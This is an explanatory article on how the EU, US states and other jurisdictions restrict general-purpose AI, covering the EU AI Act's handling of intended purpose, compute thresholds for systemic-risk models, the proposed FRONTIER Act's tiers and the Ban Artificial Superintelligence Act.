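# Restricting the design, operation and use of general-purpose AI

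## General-purpose AI and the three kinds of restriction

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) can carry out many different tasks, including some its makers never planned for. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same model can draft a contract, write computer code, tell a child a story or rank job applicants. Governments in Europe, America and Asia have begun to restrict how companies build, run and sell general-purpose AI, and some researchers want them to ban its most powerful forms. Product laws usually base their duties on what a product is for, and much of the legal difficulty with general-purpose AI arises because nobody can say in advance what it is for.

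### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A *model* is the trained mathematical core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that together turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A *system* is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, any safeguards the company has added, and sometimes tools such as a web browser. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a survey of European, Chinese and American policy, distinguishes the two on the grounds that a model alone lacks the interface or hardware needed to use it. For example, OpenAI has offered its model GPT-4 through a system called ChatGPT.

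The distinction has legal weight in the AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) sets out the final definitions. Regardless of how the company markets it, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into many products or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping. A general-purpose AI system is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. The Act defines an AI system of any kind broadly, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It does not separately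 define agents, which are systems that carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) they meet every element of the definition of an AI system.

Legal duties fall on companies and other organisations. The *provider* develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how existing law handles agents, calls the two roles rigid, and real supply chains have more than two links. For example, a laboratory might train a model, a software firm might build a recruitment tool on it, and a supermarket chain might use the tool to sort applications. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer, and each controls something that the other two cannot.

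The first stage of a system's life is planning, when the developer decides what to build and how much computing power to use. Training and testing follow. Then there is often a period of *internal use*, in which the developer uses the model inside the company, for instance to write code, before or without releasing it. The developer can release a model as an app, offer paid access to it while keeping it on its own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, people use the system, the provider monitors and updates it, and other companies may modify it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training that changes the behaviour of a finished model. The last stage is withdrawal. These stages overlap a good deal, since testing continues after release and internal use can start before training is finished.

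### Design, operating and deployment restrictions

A *design restriction* is a rule about what companies may build or what they must build into their systems. The most far-reaching examples are still proposals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds people at most of them. Such a rule would forbid building the system at all, however carefully its owner would have used it.

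An *operating restriction* is a rule on how a developer trains, tests, secures, runs or stops a system. For example, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note on the AI Act, contained a cybersecurity duty to protect the riskiest general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The final Act kept this duty.

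Operating restrictions belong both before and after release, not just in a middle stage between design and release. A thief has reason to steal the weights from the day training ends, perhaps months before any customer sees the product, and still has reason to after sales begin. Testing is mostly done before release, while the duty to report serious incidents, which the same note contained, is mostly useful afterwards. A particular law may still cover only part of this span. The note's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, left out research, development and prototyping before release.

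A *deployment restriction* is a rule on whether a company may release a system, to whom, and for what uses. One example is the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating some of them worse because of the rating. A company breaks the ban if it offers or uses a system for social scoring, but not if it merely owns a model capable of it.

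Legislators can often choose among the three kinds of restriction to address the same danger, though the three apply at different times and fail in different ways. For example, legislators may worry that a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. A design rule could require the developer to exclude certain laboratory data from training. An operating rule could require the developer to test whether the model has this ability and to protect its weights. A deployment rule could allow only vetted research institutes to use the model's biological functions.

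Restrictions of the same kind can also differ in legal form. A *ban* forbids something outright. A *licence* forbids it until the company has persuaded an authority to allow it. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, proposed a similar requirement, that general-purpose systems be assessed before sale with the involvement of an outside inspection body. A *duty to have a safeguard* lets the company go ahead on its own judgement as long as it takes the required measure, such as protection against theft. A *duty to disclose* requires the company only to provide information, such as a published summary of the content it used for training. An authority issues an *order* to one company, usually about one model, which the company must then change, restrict or withdraw.

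Each of the three kinds of restriction can take any of these forms. A state could ban a use or a training run, or require a license for either. The form determines who must act first and who is disadvantaged by uncertainty. If no one knows whether a model is dangerous, a licensing rule keeps it off the market, while a system of orders lets it stay on the market until the authority has gathered its evidence.

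### The 2021 proposal and the missing purpose

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it borrowed its method from product-safety law, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) detail in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. European product law can set different requirements for the same object depending on what its manufacturer intends it for. In their example, a manufacturer of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders lay in the ground, must follow one technical standard to sell them for roads and another to sell them for dams.

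The Commission did the same with software. The proposal defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It then sorted systems into levels of risk, which *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) lists as unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The proposal prohibited systems with unacceptable risk. High-risk systems were either safety components of products that already needed outside inspection or systems for listed sensitive purposes, such as grading students, sorting job applications, scoring creditworthiness and assessing asylum claims.

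A system's intended purpose therefore determined whether it was on the list. Boine and Rolnick show that it also determined what the duties required. Tests had to suit the intended purpose and did not need to go beyond it. The appropriate level of accuracy and the length of time the provider had to keep its logs also depended on that purpose. This is sensible for a program that sorts CVs, because it is clear what to test.

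The same procedure can be applied to a general-purpose model such as GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose that OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the proposal appeared. If its provider describes it as a tool for generating text, it falls under no heading on the list and carries no high-risk duties, even though a school could use it to grade essays. If the law instead counts every possible use as intended, the model falls under every heading, and the provider must test it for an unlimited number of purposes. Gstrein and colleagues make the same point about the risk categories, arguing that there is no basis for assigning something to one of them if by definition it has no specific purpose.

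The reason is how developers make these models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two methods. The builder of a task-specific system starts with a task and examples with known correct answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The builder of a language model hides words in ordinary text and trains the model to fill them in. The model forms an internal representation of language that is useful for translation, programming and many other tasks that nobody had to specify beforehand. A customer can later fine-tune the model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer does not need to know what the customer plans to do with it.

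Agents make the mismatch worse. *Mind The Gap* objects that an agent works in a loop, choosing tools and finding new routes to its goal, so the purpose its provider wrote down before sale may describe little of what the agent later does.

### How the Union argued its way to separate rules for models

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, made the first attempt to fix this. Its Slovenian Presidency added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft, and the French Presidency, which took over in 2022, reworked it. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the French definition, which covered systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. The drafters kept the word "intended" and dealt with the lack of a specific purpose by treating generality as the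 purpose.

Outside groups pressed for something firmer. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) defines general-purpose AI by what a system can do, and its definition covers systems with many "intended and unintended purposes". In the institute's example, a program that detects skin cancer in pictures has one purpose, a program that detects both skin cancer and potholes has two, and a general-purpose system has many more, some of them unintended. The institute wanted providers to assess foreseeable misuse, inform their customers about safety, check regularly for new risks and list their systems in a public register.

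The institute also took up an economic argument from ALLAI, an organisation concerned with responsible AI. If the law excluded general-purpose systems, the businesses using them would bear the whole burden of compliance. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on somebody else's model would have to bring that model up to the high-risk standard, which might be too expensive or technically impossible. Even with the developer's help, the firm would be fully responsible for damage and have no proper means of redress. ALLAI concluded that the exclusion, though it looks friendly to innovation, could cut small European companies off from the best models.

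OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and the question was no longer only for specialists. By the middle of 2023 the Council and the European Parliament held different positions, which the Council's note of November 2023 compares. The Council wanted an article (4b) on general-purpose *systems* that might be put to high-risk uses, and it left the Commission to adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted an article (28b) on *foundation models*, another name for large models that others can adapt. It wanted the law itself to set out duties that would apply before anyone had built the model into a product.

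The Future of Life Institute again asked for a broad definition. Its position paper *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), named after the closed negotiations among the three institutions, warned against writing the law around ChatGPT. The institute was concerned about systems that act, for example by making dangerous chemicals, or that plan over longer periods. Boine and Rolnick doubted that late additions could work at all. They compared fitting general-purpose AI into the text to putting a square peg into a round hole, because the text was based on end uses throughout.

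Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, contested Parliament's approach during the autumn. Under the compromise in the November note, every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document it, pass information to the companies building on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the draft identified partly by the amount of computing used in training, would have further duties. None of these duties depended on a model's intended purpose. For general-purpose *systems*, the draft kept the earlier purpose-based approach, with more duties when someone could use the system directly for a high-risk task. Negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and the rules for models have applied since August 2025.

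So the dispute over intended purpose ended for models but continued for systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that draft Commission guidelines reverse the default, so that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, the contracts and the terms of service. Providers would no longer avoid the classification simply by not stating a purpose, but they could still exclude high-risk uses in writing and then watch customers ignore the exclusion. It remains unsettled whether authorities may look past the stated purpose to actual use.

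### Applying the proposal to AGI

A law built on purposes had trouble with GPT-3 and had even less to offer for AGI. In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Mahler (2022) asked whether the Union's work on AI had any bearing on AGI. He read the proposal as directly regulating only specific types of narrow AI, meaning AI that excels within one given context. He thought regulating existing narrow AI should come first, because researchers were unsure whether AGI was feasible and he regarded the scenarios of a runaway superintelligence as highly controversial.

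*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) also cites Mahler's warning that once somebody has developed and deployed AGI without specific rules, the chance to shape its arrival is gone, and the time, money and expertise to regulate it may be lacking by then. This warning is in tension with the order of priorities above. Both can be true, but together they imply that legislators should wait, though not too long, without indicating when to act. Doker proposes using the transition from narrow AI to AGI to gain experience, with rules that legislators can keep revising.

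A rule for AGI would also need some other way to specify what it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) considers applications, technical methods and capabilities. A list of applications makes little sense for a technology whose defining feature is generality, and a list of methods fails because researchers disagree about which ones could produce AGI. The paper instead suggests naming particular abilities that could lead to AGI, which are easier to define than generality as a whole.

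### Are rules for models shallow?

The compromise of 2023 still has serious critics. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They contrast these models with older, task-specific systems. Tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help somebody decide about a person, so they share the dangers of discrimination, secrecy and lack of appeal, and one law can address them together. General-purpose models have no such common function. A model that writes children's stories raises questions about suitable content and creative rights. A model that drafts legal documents may invent cases or leak a client's secrets, and one that writes code may introduce security holes. A single rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use worrying. The uses still share technical properties of the model, such as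 its size or the computing used to build it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but they are poor indicators of harm.

Testing runs into the same problem. An examiner can check a loan-scoring program against past cases with known outcomes. There is no comparable set of cases for a general-purpose model, so examiners give it batteries of questions, often multiple-choice, and hope that the scores predict how it will perform in real work. Wang and colleagues call that link tenuous. They recommend that legislators regulate uses and impacts, rely on technical proxies sparingly, and consider the whole "risk chain", meaning everything between a model and an injury, including people and institutions.

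Others respond that only developers can address some risks, as the Future of Life Institute argued in 2022. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, and such a bias can pass into every news tool, teaching aid and chatbot that companies build on the model. Under rules for each use, many firms would have to deal with the same flaw, and none of them could examine the training that caused it. The institute also held that developers are best placed to estimate foreseeable uses and misuses.

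That last claim is the weak part of the reply. Wang and colleagues themselves say that a developer can know very little about what a customer will do with a fine-tuned model. The developer knows the model and the deployer knows the setting, and each lacks the other's knowledge. But the reply holds without the claim, because only the developer can change the training and some harms involve no deployer. If a spy steals the weights, or a model causes damage while its developer is using it internally, there is no hiring tool or loan decision for a rule about uses to govern.

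The charge of shallowness is therefore strong against a law that selects models by size and then requires paperwork from their makers in the hope of preventing unfair hiring. It is much weaker against a duty to keep the weights secure, which is just as concrete whatever customers later do with the model. Some legal scholarship also supports separate rules for models. *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* examines where the AI Act departs from the principle that laws should not single out a technology, and concludes that these departures, including the provisions on general-purpose models, significantly improved the Act's scope and its chances of staying useful.

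### The main instruments

The European Union has one general statute on AI. The United States has no federal equivalent, and its binding rules on the developers of the most capable models come from individual states. China regulates AI mainly through measures from its ministries and regulators. The table shows the rules as of late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | In force; some duties start only in 2027 and 2028 |
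| European Union | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary |
| United States, federal | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Pending |
| United States, federal | AI AGENT Act (discussion draft, 2026) | Pending; draft only |
| United States, federal | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | In force |
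| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) | In force |
| China | Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (2025) | In force |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) | Voluntary |

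## Deciding which systems a rule covers

A law on general-purpose AI has to specify which models it covers. Legislators cannot sort these models by intended purpose, so they use four other tests. The most common is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers write it as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. The other three are how much money a developer earns or spends, what the model can do when its capabilities are measured, and whether a regulator has named that particular model, which is called *designation*.

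### The European Union's two lines

The AI Act sets a low threshold for counting as a general-purpose model and a much higher one for counting as a model with *systemic risk*. Systemic risks are dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely, for example to public health or security.

The low line comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The Act's definition depends on "significant generality", which no instrument measures, so the guidelines supply a rule of thumb. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech still falls outside the rules because it does one narrow job, and a model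 under the line is covered if it turns out, exceptionally, to be general. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Union's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission based the 10^23 threshold on models with about a billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because a recital to the Act associates that size with generality. Its consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that several of the small models in its sample, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

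Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text with the amendments of July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is evidence of it.

A provider can contest that evidence by arguing, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model is an exception. The Commission's text of *Article 52* requires notification within two weeks of the provider reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing time long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run begins. A notification may therefore be due before the model exists.

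The provider carries the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones available at the time. The provider can support this with actual or forecast benchmark scores and with details of the model's size, training methods and expected use of tools. It cannot succeed by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks, which the provider must go on assessing and reducing. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

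The standard is based on the best models at the time, so it rises as those models improve. A provider is therefore more likely to get an exemption for a given model the later it applies.

The European Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. *Recital 111* of the Act lists some of the factors: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it has access to. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only on new grounds. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

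### Working out the number

A provider can estimate training compute from the hardware or the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed reached in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100 processors, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 10^25 operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

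The other method needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A *token* is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working back through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

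Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24

That is under the Union's high line. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 3.6 × 10^25, which is over that line but under the American one of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3 405B is close to this second case. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR put the model at about 3.8 × 10^25.

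When a model does not use all its parameters at once, N in the formula should count only those active for each token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a routing component selects a few blocks of parameters for each token. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. With N at 49 billion, the model would reach 10^25 only after about 34 trillion tokens. With N at the full trillion, it would appear to reach that threshold before 2 trillion. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but it is intended for *dense* models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

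Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, even among dense models. One model in the Commission's sample has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the 10^23 threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

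The Commission wants providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning by the provider and generating synthetic training data that the provider keeps private, even the data it discards. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Safety testing does not count, and neither does exploratory research that only taught the researchers something. The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent in the provider's best judgement. That margin does not affect the two examples above, but it would matter for a model at 8 × 10^24.

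### The line at 10^26

American legislators have mostly settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models above that threshold. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the reasoning that a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the 10^26 figure.

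California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, including both thresholds. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, left the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations.

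The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a pending bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with enough revenue and enough spending on AI would move into higher tiers. Officials would recalculate both amounts on the first day of every month, using totals for the preceding 36 months and including affiliates.

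| Rule | Status | Compute | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Non-binding guideline | Over 10^23 | None | None |
| EU, systemic risk | In force | Over 10^25, rebuttable | None | None |
| California, large frontier developer | In force | Over 10^26 | Over $500M a year | None |
| New York, large frontier developer | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Over $500M a year | None |
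| South Korea, safety duties | In force | 10^26 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Bill | Over 10^26 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Bill | Over 10^26 | Over $50M in 36 months | At least $1B in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Bill | Over 10^26 | Over $5B in 36 months | At least $10B in 36 months |

Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A very large developer would have to let a licensed outside body assess its work continuously.

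These American rules use compute as part of the definition, whereas the European Union uses it as evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a developer just over 10^26 operations would be covered even if its model were weak, and the regulator could not cover a dangerous model at half that figure. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise the thresholds. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise them, since it lets ordinary firms cross them, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them, since they achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

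### When a proxy stops working

A rule's purpose may be hard to state exactly, so its drafters write the rule in terms of a *proxy*, something easier to observe. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the law and AI institute LawAI, calls a rule *misspecified* when enforcing the proxy no longer serves the purpose. Such a rule can be *overinclusive*, covering things it has no reason to cover, or *underinclusive*, missing things it should cover.

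Rules normally cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. In an example that LawAI takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour stops some safe drivers and lets some dangerous ones pass, but it is easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely". For a rule on AI, these errors need to stay small as the technology changes.

LawAI's closest precedent for the compute thresholds is the US export control on supercomputers in the 1990s, which was meant to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons designers. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers improved, the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, finally to 85,000. By then buyers could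 link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government had more or less kept up with faster machines by raising the limit, but no sensible limit would have covered clusters, because each machine in a cluster was too slow to reach it. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

Training compute has both of these problems. Efficiency gains make a threshold out of date, though regulators can in principle correct this by changing it. Learning from other models and computing at the time of use are more like the clusters, because they add capability that the training compute total does not reflect.

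LawAI reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Costs fall like this because computing gets cheaper, which lets more companies afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, and because algorithms improve, which lets models below the threshold do more. The threshold therefore becomes both overinclusive and underinclusive.

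*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 within months, and that experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although Article 51 lets it change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). At the end of July the threshold was still 10^25.

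Whether a threshold should rise as the best models improve depends on its purpose. The European Union defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a cheap model that can do what the best ones did three years ago no longer qualifies. That makes sense if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do. It makes less sense if the aim is to prevent particular dangers, because a model that could guide an amateur through growing a virus does not become safer when better models appear.

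**Learning from another model.** In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model from the example above, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and it writes 1 trillion tokens of worked answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the answers takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on those tokens and 9 trillion others, which adds 1.8 × 10^24. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the Union's threshold, although the student has learned from a model far above it. If the teacher's answers are publicly accessible, the total also excludes the compute used to write them, because the Commission accepts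 that developers may be unable to tell such text from other public text.

A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but that would also misclassify some models. For example, a small model trained by a very large teacher only to summarise e-mails would count as a frontier model.

**Computation at the time of use.** A finished model can often do better if its operator lets it work longer, either by reasoning at length before it answers or by producing many answers so that the operator can keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does this extra work. The figures are illustrative, but a developer can move computation from training to use in this way, and the law counts only the computation used in training.

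Ansari adds that software around a model can turn a modest model into a strong agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and that developers can compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware. In either case, customers may add or spread the capability long after the developer filed its estimate.

Ansari also reports that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways round a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using heavy computation when the model is run. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by requiring a provider to count the compute used for its own fine-tuning and for producing any existing weights it builds into a new model, but they don't count computation at the time of use. When a different company modifies a model, separate rules determine who is responsible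 for the result.

Ansari correctly observes that the existing thresholds do not address the subject. But the EU's designation criteria include autonomy and access to tools, so the Commission can take some of this into account one model at a time.

### The weak points of the other tests

A company's revenue and spending are a reasonable measure of whether it can afford lawyers and auditors, but a worse measure of danger than compute. The FRONTIER Act places developers in its higher tiers only if they meet thresholds for both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report safety incidents and could receive an emergency order, but it would owe no safety framework or audit. A company with $20 billion to spend hardly needs the relief that the revenue condition might offer young companies.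 The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk", and by that standard the revenue condition is the wrong test. Spending alone would be better, though it would also miss a cheaply trained student model.

Capability is the most direct test, and bills to prohibit superintelligence rely on it, each with its own definition. Its main drawback is that the results come late. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after it is on the market. Wang and colleagues also criticise the weak link between test scores and real work, and a provider seeking an exemption has an interest in low scores. The Commission said in its guidelines that later delegated acts would specify the tools for measuring high-impact capabilities. But according to LexisNexis,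 the internal note that made the compute review a priority for 2026 put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. For now, European law is meant to test capability but relies mostly on the compute figure as a proxy.

Designation doesn't use a formula, so a developer cannot design a model to finish just below a threshold. But it depends on what the regulator knows. The provider of a model below the 10^25 threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which has to learn of the model from the press, a complaint or the scientific panel. The model could be in use for months before then, and the provider's extra duties start only once the Commission informs the provider. Companies also find it harder to plan around an official's judgement than around a number.

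### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for keeping compute as a test is that it is the only one of the four that developers can reliably apply in time for duties that must begin early. A rule on protecting weights from theft, for example, does little good if the developer finds out a year after training that it was covered. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take. It learns the model's capabilities during training and afterwards, and the number of users and the revenue later still.

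A compute threshold is also easy to apply. A small firm can calculate 6ND in a minute and see that its model is far below 10^25, whereas capability tests might take months. Outsiders can make the same calculation when a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training data, as the Austrian regulator's estimate for Llama shows.

Critics of compute thresholds tend to disagree about what role they should have. Hooker, as reported by Ansari, calls them shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and risk does not always rise with compute. Ansari accepts much of this but still wants thresholds as a pre-screen. Despite its warnings about supercomputers, LawAI thought some proxy of this kind was almost certainly necessary to put the 2023 executive order into practice. Wang and colleagues recommend using technical proxies sparingly, which still leaves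 room for a filter used only to decide whose models deserve a closer look.

Hooker's objection is strong against a threshold that settles whether a model is covered, but much weaker against one that only starts an inquiry. In the second case, the provider of a harmless model above the threshold has to file a notification, argue for an exemption, and meet some extra duties in the meantime, while a dangerous model below the threshold may get no scrutiny. This difference favours a fairly low threshold, with a way to exempt models that should not be covered and to add those that should. The EU's law works this way, although its threshold is becoming outdated and the Commission has been slow to say how it will measure capability.

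The FRONTIER Act sets the high threshold without either correction. Even its emergency powers cover only frontier models, so a distilled model at 3 × 10^25 operations would fall outside them however dangerous it proved to be. This might be acceptable if officials could change the threshold quickly. LawAI recommends frequent review, a stated purpose in the text, and fast updates, and gives an example of a fast update. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and kept selling them there. In October 2023 the department announced a rule restricting the modified chips, which took effect in less than a week. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same department would have to wait at least 180 days after publishing a new threshold before applying it, and it could only raise the threshold.

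## Banning or pausing the development of certain systems

The most severe design restriction is a ban on building a certain kind of system. The leading American example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a pending bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI.

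### From open letters to legislation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

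In 2025, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, signed a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement set no fixed length for the ban, unlike the 2023 letter, which had asked for a pause of a certain length.

In March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both appeals and proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Inspectors can easily find a building site, but companies could have kept training models in their existing data centres, and the moratorium would have delayed harmless services along with dangerous ones. The September bill instead applies to the AI systems themselves.

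### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the sponsors' press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, disempowerment includes overthrowing the federal government.

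Some accounts of the bill use an earlier, broader definition from a summary that its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published on 3 September, before they released the text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as the summary was titled, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they described a system that exceeds people in most domains. This is a considerably higher bar, since a system can equal people at many things without surpassing them at most.

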